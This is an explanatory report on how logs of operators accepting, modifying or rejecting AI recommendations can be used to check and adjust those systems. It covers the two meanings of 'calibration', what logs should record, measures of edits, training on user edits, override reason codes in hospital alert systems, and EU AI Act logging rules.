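# Using Operator Overrides and Rejections to Calibrate AI Recommendation Systems

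## What overrides and calibration are

Many AI systems recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Hospital software proposes a drug to a doctor; a risk-assessment tool recommends that a judge keep a defendant in jail before trial; a planning program recommends how much stock a shop should order; a coding tool offers a programmer the next few lines. The person can follow the recommendation, change it or ignore it, and the software can usually log the choice. These logs grow quickly, and developers can use them to try to correct the system by adjusting it where people keep disagreeing with its recommendations. This is roughly what it means to use overrides to calibrate a recommendation system, but "calibrate" has two meanings, and a system can be well calibrated in one sense and badly calibrated in the other.

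### Acceptance, modification and rejection

In this report, a *recommendation system* is any system that proposes an action or output which a person can accept, change or reject. The *operator* is the person who receives the recommendation and makes the decision. Acceptance means doing what the system recommended. Any other decision is an *override*, which is a *modification* if it keeps part of the recommendation and a *rejection* if it keeps none.

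In an invented example, the operators are clerks in a firm's accounts department. They use a model that reads each incoming invoice and gives the probability that it contains an error, such as a wrong price or a delivery charge nobody agreed to. The system recommends action, here holding all or part of the invoice for a check, when that probability is above a *cut-off* of 0.5. Otherwise it recommends payment. A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense if paying a faulty invoice costs the firm about as much as delaying a sound one.

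If the system recommends holding a €4,000 invoice in full, a clerk who pays all of it has rejected the recommendation. A clerk who pays €3,400 for the goods and holds only the €600 delivery charge has modified it, because part of the recommended hold is still in place. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides doctors' responses to clinical AI in the same way, but defines a modification as any "different but related action", which leaves more room for argument about where modification ends and rejection begins.

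In one month the clerks see 1,000 recommendations. They accept 880, reject 70 and modify 50. The *override rate* is

$$\frac{\text{rejections} + \text{modifications}}{\text{recommendations that operators saw and could act on}} = \frac{70 + 50}{1{,}000} = 12\%.$$

The denominator should include only recommendations that a clerk had the chance to reject. If the software also pays 200 small invoices without showing them to anyone, counting those would lower the rate to 10% even though the clerks' opinion of the model had not changed. A 12% rate also does not mean much on its own. Singh and colleagues cite a review of hospital drug alerts in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96% across studies. The review threshold, which is the rate at which an organisation should start to investigate its model, is a separate problem.

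### Two meanings of "calibrating" a system

Calibrating the invoice system can mean making its probabilities match how often invoices contain errors, or making its recommendations match what the clerks do.

The statistical meaning is the older. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) defines calibration as agreement between predicted probabilities and observed event frequencies, and credits the definition to a 1982 paper by Dawid. Write $\hat p$ for the score that the model gives an invoice, and $Y = 1$ if the invoice contains an error. The model is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

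$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p.$$

If the scores are calibrated, about 30% of the invoices scored 0.3 contain an error, as do about 80% of those scored 0.8. Average calibration is a weaker condition that requires only that the mean score equal the overall share of invoices with errors.

Some authors instead use the model's confidence in its most likely answer. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of ten cases at a confidence of 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven of its answers are correct, but not if only four are. An invoice scored 0.3 would count as one of these cases, because the model gives 0.7 to the answer "no error". Neither definition involves operators. A model can also be perfectly calibrated and still be useless to the clerks, for example if it gives every invoice the same score, equal to the overall share of faulty invoices.

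The other meaning takes people's behaviour as the target. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) uses this meaning explicitly. Its method collects repeated human answers to the same question and adjusts a model until its probabilities match the spread of those answers. In accounts, this would mean that if seven in ten clerks would hold an invoice, the model should score it 0.7, whether or not it contains an error. That is a reasonable aim for a question with several acceptable answers, but an invoice either contains an error or doesn't, and the clerks' opinion is only evidence about which. The term is also used more loosely to describe a system that operators seldom override. Singh and colleagues describe a naive model that would treat an override rate of 55% as evidence of "moderate miscalibration", a reading they reject.

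From here on *calibrated* keeps its statistical meaning, and the match with operators goes by the plain name of agreement.

A system can have either property without the other. In the same invented example, the model scores thirty invoices, ten from each of three trades, and someone later checks all thirty, regardless of what the clerks decided.

| Ten invoices for | Score of each | Recommendation | What the clerks do | Faulty invoices |
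|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight | 0.6 | Hold | Hold 6, pay 4 | 6 |
| Catering | 0.9 | Hold | Hold 10 | 6 |
| Printing | 0.3 | Pay | Pay 10 | 6 |

The model is calibrated on freight, since it gave each of the ten invoices a score of 0.6 and six were faulty. The clerks still overrode it four times, because they had phoned the carrier and knew which four invoices were right. Adjusting the score would not eliminate the overrides. The ten invoices are identical in every field the model receives, so it must give them all the same recommendation. If it had recommended paying them, the clerks would have overridden it six times instead of four.

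Catering is the reverse case, with agreement but no calibration. The clerks held all ten invoices, so the override rate is zero, but a score of 0.9 implies that nine were faulty and only six were. Overrides could not have exposed this gap, because the clerks respond to the recommendation, which is the same for 0.6 and 0.9 since both are above the cut-off. The gap would start to matter if the firm raised the cut-off to 0.7, for example, or used the scores to decide which invoices to check first.

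The model gave each of the ten printing invoices a 0.3 probability of being faulty. The correct probability was 0.6, which would have put them above the cut-off. The clerks noticed nothing and accepted all ten recommendations, so the log for that batch contains only acceptances. The firm paid six faulty invoices as a result.

Averages would not have helped either. The mean score over all thirty invoices is 0.6 and 18 of them, or 60%, were faulty, so the model meets the weaker condition of average calibration while being badly off on two trades out of three. (Ten invoices per trade are enough for the arithmetic but far too few for a real test. A model perfectly calibrated at 0.6 would by chance produce four or fewer faulty invoices, or eight or more, in about a third of such batches.)

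*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence of the same separation. In the study, 150 people recruited online saw forecasts from a neural network trained to predict rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Thirty people saw each of five versions. A standard correction cut the average gap between the network's probabilities and the observed frequencies from about 9 percentage points to under 1, but it did not bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts. A further adjustment did, by deliberately moving the calibrated probabilities away from the observed frequencies to offset the way people misjudge probabilities. For example, if people treat a stated 90% as 80%, the system should state 90% when the true figure is 80%. Decisions tracked this version significantly more closely than any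 other, and a second experiment with loan applications gave the same result.

So people followed another version more closely than the calibrated one. The participants were lay people imagining an outing, and clerks who handle invoices all day may well read probabilities differently, so the size of the effect probably does not transfer to them. Participants also reported much the same trust in the system in every version, which is a reason to look at what operators do as well as what they report.

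### From disagreement to correction

Checking all thirty invoices takes the most work in the example. To find out whether a model is calibrated, someone has to establish the truth about each case, which can take a long time. A faulty invoice may not surface until the year-end audit, if at all. An override, by contrast, arrives within minutes of the recommendation and comes from someone who knows the suppliers. It also takes no extra work, since the clerk already has to decide what to do with each invoice.

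Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, make this case for medicine. They compare overrides with the data behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which developers train a chatbot on people's choices between alternative answers. Developers normally have to commission those choices. The company estimates that 50 clinicians looking after chronically ill patients would produce 500,000 to 750,000 recorded responses to recommendations in six months of ordinary work. Developers can also use a patient's later health to check whether an override was a good idea. Singh and colleagues describe the figures as illustrative, and they had not yet reported any validation of their method.

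An override shows that an operator disagreed with the model, but it doesn't by itself show that the model was wrong or that developers should move it towards the operator's judgement. *NPO* (2025) makes that inference in a simulation, where the program compares its score for a case with a simulated operator's score. A wide gap triggers an override, and the program treats the feedback as ground truth and retrains on it. The inference always holds in the simulation because the operator's preference is defined as correct. In an accounts department, whether an invoice is faulty doesn't depend on what the clerk decides, and a clerk may pay it for reasons unrelated to errors, such as the supplier being on the phone demanding the money.

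The inference also combines the claim that the model is wrong with the claim that it should be moved towards the operators' decisions. Even if the model is wrong, the operators may be wrong too, and the adjustment would then replace one error with another.

Operators can be right to override even a well-calibrated system, though. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgement with simple statistical formulas, and Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells his most famous example. A table of past behaviour gives a Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on any Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows about it will rightly put the chance near zero. The table may still be well calibrated, because broken legs are rare and the professor may still go on nine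 in ten of all the Fridays scored at 0.9. It is wrong about this Friday because it doesn't record injuries. The clerks who phoned the carrier also had information that their system lacked. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, include this in their model of judges and doctors, where person and algorithm each hold information that the other lacks.

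Anyone can claim that a case is different, so Meehl did not conclude that people should override freely. According to Recht, he proposed counting how often such claims prove right and ignoring the person if the table does better. Later evidence has added to his reasons for doubting these claims. Recht cites a meta-analysis of 136 predictions that Grove and colleagues published in 2000. Formulas beat experts by at least five percentage points in 46% of the comparisons, experts came out substantially ahead in fewer than 6%, and the rest were close. A 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions favoured statistical methods in 52% and experts in 10%.

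These counts bear less directly on broken legs than they may seem to. Meehl's question is about experts and formulas that work from the same data, but a broken leg is a fact that only the expert has. His own test still applies to such exceptions. In the accounts department, that means finding out in how many of the 70 rejections the clerk was right about the invoice, which can't be determined from the 12% override rate.

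## Recording what operators change

To check the 70 rejections, someone has to go back to those invoices and compare the model's inputs, the clerk's decision and the truth about each invoice. A log that records only "rejected" is little help.

Singh and colleagues propose a fuller record for each recommendation:

$$I_t = (s_t, r_t, \delta_t, a_t, k, c, o_{t+\Delta})$$

Here $s_t$ is the patient's state at time $t$, $r_t$ the recommendation, $\delta_t$ the response (accept, modify or reject), $a_t$ the clinician's action, $k$ the clinician and $c$ the clinic's payment contract. The last term, $o_{t+\Delta}$, is the patient's outcome after a follow-up period $\Delta$, such as blood pressure at 30 days, so the software has to add it to the record later.

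This record has no fields for the model's version, the screen the clinician saw or how long she took. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses a log from GitHub Copilot, a coding tool that displays suggested code in grey as the programmer types. Each entry contains a time, an event (shown, accepted or rejected), the prompt sent to the model and the suggestion. This log has different gaps, as it doesn't include any later outcome or what the programmer did to the code after accepting it.

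A log for the invoice system needs the fields of both, and a few more.

| Field | Example | Question with no answer if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Invoice, order and price list at the moment of scoring | Was the clerk's reason already in the model's inputs? |
| Model version | 3.2 | Did overrides fall because the model changed or because the clerks did? |
| Recommendation and score | Hold €4,000; 0.62 | Is the model calibrated, and do overrides cluster near the cut-off? |
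| Display | "Hold", without the score | What was the clerk responding to? |
| Response | Modified | Did anyone decide, or did the invoice go through by default? |
| Final action | Hold €600, pay €3,400 | How large was the change, and in which direction? |
| Operator | Clerk 14 | Do all the clerks disagree, or only one? |
| Time taken | 40 seconds | Did the clerk have time to check anything? |
| Later outcome | Supplier cancelled the delivery charge | Who was right? |

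The system should save a copy of the model's inputs when it makes each recommendation. If developers rebuild them a year later from the live database, they may test the model against a price list that did not exist when the clerk decided. The system should also record the model's version number, because a monthly override rate can hide a change of model. Suppose that in one month clerks overrode 90 of the old version's 500 recommendations and 30 of the new version's 500. The month's override rate would be 12%, but the rates for the two versions would be 18% and 6%.

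The operator field matters because people edit very differently. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, individual physicians changed an average of between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how they edited such drafts. About 85% were moderate editors, while a group of 28 made changes to clinical terms that averaged seven times as large. If developers pool the edits without names, the edits from those 28 people can look like a general complaint about the software.

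Timestamps show the most time an operator could have spent on a recommendation, but she may have spent some or all of it on something else. Mozannar and colleagues used recordings from 21 programmers who went back over 1,096 suggestions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment, such as checking the suggestion or thinking about their own code. A model predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time from the ordinary log and 83.6% of the time with the programmers' labels added, so ordinary logs miss much of what affects an operator's response.

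Decisions can also change later. A clerk accepts a recommendation to pay, and three weeks later a colleague finds a wrong price and asks for the money back. Unless the firm logs the reversal, the case remains a plain acceptance, and the firm loses some of its best evidence of a missed error. The firm should log the reversal as a new event with its own date, linked to the original record. Overwriting the acceptance would distort the trend, because clerks have had less time to reverse recent decisions than older ones, so the latest months would always look better than they were.

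### Which recommendations count

A Copilot user accepts a suggestion by pressing a key. If she keeps typing instead, the software logs a rejection, whether she read the suggestion and disliked it or never looked at it. Over two weeks, 535 programmers at Microsoft saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted 33,523. Mozannar and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 21.4%, but dividing these counts gives 19.9%. The published rate implies a denominator of about 157,000, so they may have left out suggestions that ended without a logged response.

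The choice can matter much more than that. Suppose the invoice software issues 1,300 recommendations in the next month. The clerks again accept 880, reject 70 and modify 50, which leaves 300. Of these, 160 sit unopened in the queue of a clerk on leave, and clerks postpone another 100 until a supplier replies. They open the other 40 and close them without responding, and the software pays those invoices when they fall due.

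| How the firm treats the 300 | Calculation | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all of them as rejections | (120 + 300) / 1,300 | 32.3% |
| Adds all of them to the denominator only | 120 / 1,300 | 9.2% |
| Leaves out the unopened and postponed ones | 120 / 1,040 | 11.5% |

Only the bottom line is limited to recommendations that operators saw and could act on. Nobody saw the 160. The firm should count the postponed 100 once the clerks decide them, under the month in which the system made the recommendation. The 40 belong in the denominator, but no clerk rejected them, so the firm should report them separately as a no-response rate of 3.8%. Otherwise clerks who stopped responding to recommendations they disliked would bring the override rate down. Under the top line's rule, the one clerk's holiday alone would double the rate from 12% to 24%.

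Even an explicit choice can misrepresent what the operator did. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. The software showed a draft beside each patient's message, and the clinician chose whether to start from it or from a blank page. Clinicians chose the draft for 529 replies (58%), but only 227 of those (25% of all replies) kept enough of its wording to pass a 10% threshold for matching words. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues note that some clinicians may have opened the draft by accident. The hospital could therefore report its rate of use as 58% or 25%, depending on whether it counts clicks or compares texts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports similar results from other pilots, where few clinicians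 used the drafts and nearly all who did edited them before sending.

Missing measurements also make edit data harder to interpret. In the note-drafting pilot, the vendor supplied edit measurements for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. Among those, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the software's words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. These figures suggest strong approval, but the remaining notes may differ.

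### Measuring the change

For a number, the diff is the final value minus the recommended one. A clerk who holds €600 when the system recommends €4,000 produces a diff of −€3,400. The sign is worth keeping because it shows whether the operator lowered or raised the recommendation. If ten clerks each cut a recommended hold of €1,000 by €200, the mean diff is −€200. If five cut it by €200 and five raise it by €200, the mean diff is zero. The mean size of the changes is €200 in both cases, so a firm needs the signed mean as well to tell them apart.

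Singh and colleagues argue that a modification is more informative than other responses because it indicates that the clinician preferred another action, that the recommendation was roughly right, and which way to adjust it. They call the direction of that adjustment the direction of improvement, which assumes that the clinician was right. Limits on the operator's choice can also fix the direction in advance. Nobody can hold more than the whole invoice, so any modification to a recommended full hold reduces the amount held, however good the model is.

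A structured plan needs a comparison field by field. Suppose the invoice system recommends a small plan and the clerk changes it.

| Field | Recommended | Final | Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount to hold | €4,000 | €600 | Replaced |
| Query | Unit price | Delivery charge | Replaced |
| Send to | Purchasing | (none) | Removed |
| Phone | (none) | Carrier | Added |
| Review after | 14 days | 14 days | Kept |

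Four of the five fields changed, but counting them gives the phone call the same weight as €3,400, so the firm has to decide which fields matter. The software should also match fields by name. If a clerk inserts a step at the top of a ten-step plan, a comparison by position would find ten replacements and an addition instead of one addition.

The usual measure of changes to text is *edit distance*, also known as Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A draft message to a supplier might read "We will pay €3,400 by 14 May". If a clerk changes it to "You will receive €3,400 by 14 May at the latest", the edit distance is five words (two substitutions and three insertions), but the supplier learns nothing different. If another clerk changes the draft to "We will pay €2,400 by 14 May", the distance is only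 one word, or one character, but the supplier gets €1,000 less.

In medical notes, edits of the same size often differ in how much they change the meaning. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, give the examples of "right arm" shortened to "R arm" and "due to" changed to "likely due to". Both are one-word edits, but only the second changes the diagnosis, from a stated cause to a probable one. In another example, the draft prescribed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug and the clinician corrected it to 500 mg.

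Guo and colleagues took 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, ran a standard word-by-word comparison of drafts and final versions, and found 1,804 changes: 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. Eight coders then read the changes in context, grouped into 713 units, and labelled what each unit altered, with several labels allowed per unit. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of units, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%, compared with only 4.5% for abbreviations and 4.1% for expressions of certainty. So most of these edits touched clinical content, which is a reason to take them seriously. But the coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample also contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often a draft needed no correction.

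Edits that change how certain a draft sounds deserve attention, even though they make up a small share of all edits. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced wording in AI drafts, they added hedges more often than they removed them. This suggests that the drafts systematically overstate certainty, but a developer who looks only at long edits would miss the pattern.

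The share of drafted words that operators keep can hide large changes. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the software wrote 44,589 words across 248 notes, and doctors kept 95% of them, deleting 2,274. But the doctors also added 18,140 words, about two for every five that the software had written. (These counts imply about 60,500 words in the final notes, but the study reports 54,140.) This measure is therefore nearly useless for drafts that leave things out. It is safer to store both the draft and the final text in full, so that developers can compute other measures later.

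### Learning from the edits

If a diff captures what the operator wanted, developers can use it to bring the next draft closer. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set out an early version of this idea for language models. Their framework, PRELUDE, treats edits as the product of a hidden preference that the system can describe in words. Their algorithm, CIPHER, works in a loop:

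1. The user asks for a text, and the system looks up the most similar past requests and the preferences it inferred from them.
2. It merges these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", adds that to its instructions and writes a draft.
3. The user edits the draft, and the edit distance is the cost of that round.
4. If the cost is above a small tolerance, the language model writes a description of the preference that would explain the edit, and the system stores it with the request. Otherwise it stores the description it had just used.

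CIPHER changes the model's instructions but not the model itself. Gao and colleagues tested it over 200 rounds with GPT-4 simulating the user. They gave this user a preference for each type of document, which the system could not see. CIPHER cut the total edit distance by 31% for summarising documents and by 73% for writing emails. Two simpler methods that inferred a single preference for all documents did worse on summaries than no learning. An average of edits from different situations may suit none of them, which is another reason to store the inputs.

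Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, went on to retrain the model. They point out that developers can use the same edit in several ways. They can train the model to imitate the edited text, train it to prefer the edited text to its own draft, or treat the edit distance as a cost to reduce. The analysis assumes that users tend to edit towards better text. Write $q(y' \mid x, y)$ for the probability that a user who receives draft $y$ for request $x$ turns it into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ for the ideal model. Then

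$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

The assumption is that if the ideal model would be three times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, users are three times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as the reverse. This presupposes that operators know better.

The experiments again used simulated users. A thorough editor fixed everything that departed from the hidden preference, while a partial editor fixed only some of those departures. Each model trained on edits from one of these editors and was then tested with a thorough editor. The table gives the average edit distance relative to draft length, so lower is better. Misra and colleagues did not test the method that learns from cost.

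| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer it to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training the model to imitate edited summaries helped a great deal when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. A busy operator may fix the worst sentence and send the rest without approving of it, and a model that imitates the result learns the remaining faults along with the correction. Training on preferences avoids this problem in theory, but it made the model worse when the edits to summaries were thorough. Combining the two methods did far better on summaries, though not on emails. No method was best in every case, and the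 users in these tests were programs with fixed preferences.

Real operators also add facts the model didn't have. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines 30,000 patient encounters from software that drafts medical notes. Most of the researchers have ties to Abridge, a company that makes such software. The paper estimates that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one *ungrounded* edit, meaning a clinical change with no support in the model's inputs. For example, a doctor might add a laboratory result that arrived after the software wrote its draft. The edit is correct, but a model trained on it learns to write down laboratory results it has never received.

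To measure the damage with data they could share, the researchers built a substitute dataset from 5,821 hospital admissions in a public archive. Three small language models drafted summaries of each stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what the clinicians had written. Training on these edits brought all three models closer to the clinicians' summaries, so a developer who measured only that agreement would have seen improvement. But the training also made the models less faithful to the patients' records. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94, another from 2.92 to 1.95, and the third from 2.32 to 2.14.

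Jeong and colleagues then split each diff into *atomic edits*, the smallest changes that serve a single purpose, and undid the ungrounded ones before training. This kept most of the gain in agreement and largely preserved accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight, they found the original model better grounded than the one trained on raw edits. After filtering, the retrained model was at least as good as the original in nine. Ten cases are very few, and the edits were simulated, but the mechanism is plausible and the fall in accuracy appeared in all three models.

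For one model's drafts, the filter's labels for grounded and ungrounded edits matched clinicians' judgements in only 78% of cases. It did much worse at separating personal habits of style from improvements that any clinician would want, agreeing with experts on 13 of 25 edits. The archive may also lack notes that the clinicians had at the time, which would make some grounded edits look ungrounded. Developers of a live system can avoid this problem by saving the inputs with each recommendation. Even then, the filter can't recover why an operator made a change, so the log needs to include the operator's reason.

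### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act covers part of this for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in medicine, credit scoring and courts. An ordinary invoice checker probably wouldn't be in that class.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These include the period of each use, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not explicitly require the log to contain the operator's response or a diff.

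Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough) and stop it safely. Those people must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act therefore ensures that they can override the system, but it does not clearly require a record of each override.

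These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk in themselves, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, providers and the organisations that use their systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months could be too short to connect a decision on an invoice with its outcome if the error surfaces only at the year-end audit.

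## Recording why operators reject a recommendation

The diff for the €4,000 invoice records that a clerk paid €3,400 and held the delivery charge, but not why. She may have phoned the carrier, noticed that the system was using last year's price list, or followed a manager's instruction never to keep that supplier waiting. The firm should respond differently in each case, so it needs a *reason annotation*, the code or free text an operator gives to explain an override.

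A reason code is an option on a menu, such as "price already agreed". Software can count codes as they arrive and compare them between operators or months, but operators can only pick reasons that someone thought of in advance. They can report unexpected problems in free text, but someone has to read it.

Most of the evidence on both comes from hospitals. Their software shows a doctor an alert, for example about two drugs that interact, and often prompts her for a reason if she overrides it. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules that people wrote, such as "warn if potassium is below 3.0", rather than a model's probabilities.

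### How the menu shapes the answer

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) compared the menus of override reasons at ten sites. The menus ranged from 3 to 100 reasons, and many sites offered reasons unrelated to drug interactions. The paper sorted the 177 different reasons into twelve categories, three of which covered 78% of overrides: "will monitor or take precautions", "not clinically significant" and "benefit outweighs risk". Of these three, only "not clinically significant" is a complaint about the alert. A doctor who picks either of the others may well agree that the interaction is real. Many of the reasons also commit the doctor to a later step, such as a blood test, which the doctor then has to remember to order.

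Adding "other" to the menu of reasons doesn't help much if operators don't explain what they mean by it. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of American primary care, doctors chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides and typed an explanation for only 18.

The data can be much worse than that. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined two and a half years of alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors overrode 4,231,743 of 4,446,730 alerts (95.2%). Each time, the software required them to choose from a menu and then offered a free-text box.

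| Recorded reason | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approved override | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| No overridden reason selected | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| Physician clinical judgement | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Seven other options | 228,032 | 5.4% |
| Free text | 13,461 | 0.3% |

Two menu options accounted for 81% of the overrides, and neither gives a reason for the override. One was "No overridden reason selected". The other, "Physician approved override", identifies only who made the decision, which a log with an operator field already records. Of the free-text entries, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", and only about one override in a thousand had a readable comment.

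The doctors often had good reasons. Two clinical pharmacists read the patients' records for 307 of the overrides and judged 244 of them appropriate, but only 16 of the 37 that concerned a new drug allergy. The codes could not have separated the appropriate overrides from the inappropriate ones. The menu also had no option for prescribing the same drug in several strengths, which may have been a very common reason for overrides. Nearly 80% of the alerts warned that a drug was a duplicate, and a doctor could trigger several of these by making up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths. A code for this reason would have helped the hospitals find a rule they could fix.

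Screen layout affects the answers too. *How to Develop and Implement a Computerized Decision Support System* (Catho, Centemero and colleagues, 2021) describes antibiotic-prescribing software at two Swiss hospital organisations. Both versions asked doctors which infection they were treating. In one, doctors had to type "Other" before a text box appeared, and very few did. In the other, free text was much easier to reach and doctors used it far more, often for infections already on the list. Catho and colleagues conclude that people type when typing takes less effort than searching a list, which here had hundreds of entries. In Riyadh the text box was an extra step after the menu, and almost nobody wrote anything sensible in it. A firm therefore can't use the share of free text to measure how well its menu fits.

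A menu can also make a postponed decision look like a disagreement. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended blood-pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times in a year. Doctors overrode it 742 times, or about 60%, and asked for a reminder at the next visit another 182 times. They gave these reasons for the overrides:

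| Reason | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 |
| Will order different dose | 11 |
| Other | 81 |

The three most common reasons, which make up 88% of the overrides, are all things a doctor might do before deciding. The alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart, and she couldn't continue until she answered it. One doctor commented, "Never met him yet."

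If the clinics left out postponed decisions until doctors made them, as the invoice firm should, 411 alerts would remain. Doctors overrode 92 of these, so the override rate would be 22% instead of 60%. But 22% isn't the rate of disagreement either, because the menu had no "I disagree" option. A doctor who thought the advice was wrong could choose "other" or promise to review the chart. Explicit disagreement appeared only in the 98 free-text comments, such as "home BP excellent" and "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease).

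Some doctors who overrode the alert probably followed its recommendation anyway. In a randomised trial, doctors who saw the alert ordered the kind of treatment it recommended more often than doctors who didn't (49.9% versus 34.6%). Samal and colleagues suggest that some doctors dismissed the alert and then placed the order by another route. A log that stops at the override would not include those orders.

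### What comments can find

Comments can expose faults that nobody thought to include in a menu of reasons. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) followed up a student's chance discovery of angry override comments at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. One alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one. Doctors had replied "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the software filed it under a separate drug class that the rule didn't include.

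Aaron and colleagues then looked for such faults systematically. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules showed at least one alert, and 120 of these received ten or more comments, 36,369 in total. For each of the 120, a reviewer read 50 randomly chosen comments, or all of them if there were fewer, and checked them against the patient's record and the rule's logic. She classed a rule as broken if at least one alert had fired contrary to the rule's stated logic. If none had, but the rule had failed to account for an important fact in a patient's chart at least once, she classed it as "not broken, but could be improved". A second reviewer assessed the findings for each rule, and the two settled disagreements by discussion.

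Aaron and colleagues found 62 broken rules, 13 that could be improved and 45 with no fault. The 75 faulty rules were 62.5% of those they examined and 26.6% of all active rules. They call this a lower bound because they didn't investigate the 162 rules with few or no comments. However, one bad alert was enough to class a rule as broken, so the count may include rules that misfired very rarely. Other faults were large. An alert about low potassium also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number, and correcting this cut the alerts from 977 to 474 a week.

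A hospital with less time would want to know which rules to check first, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of ranking them:

- *Comment frequency* is the number of comments divided by the number of alerts.
- The *cranky word list* gives the share of a rule's comments that contain words or punctuation suggesting frustration or a fault.
- The *classifier* gives the share of comments that a simple statistical model (naive Bayes) flags as worth investigating. It learned from ten comments per rule that a person had labelled.

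The table shows how many of the top-ranked rules were faulty. The bottom row is the average for a random order, given that 75 of the 120 rules were faulty.

| Ranking | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment frequency | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Cranky word list | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |
| Random order | 6.3 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen faulty rule above a randomly chosen sound one. Aaron and colleagues write that comment frequency did worse than a random ranking. That is true at the top of the list, where a random order would put eight or fewer faulty rules in the top 20 only about 2% of the time. Over the whole list, though, its AUC of 0.487 is practically the same as chance. Comment frequency may do poorly at the top because some alerts prompt doctors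 to type information in the comment box, so a rule can collect many comments and still work well.

The word list did nearly as well as the classifier and took much less work. But both had an advantage in this test, because the reviewers had found the faults by reading comments. If a rule misfired and no one commented on it, it would count as sound. The results show that both methods can find the faults a careful reader of comments would find, which may not be all of them.

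Staff at the hospital group now receive all of the previous day's comments by email, with the cranky ones highlighted, instead of using either method to decide which to read. The comments averaged 25 characters, and there were only about 55 a day (36,369 over 22 months).

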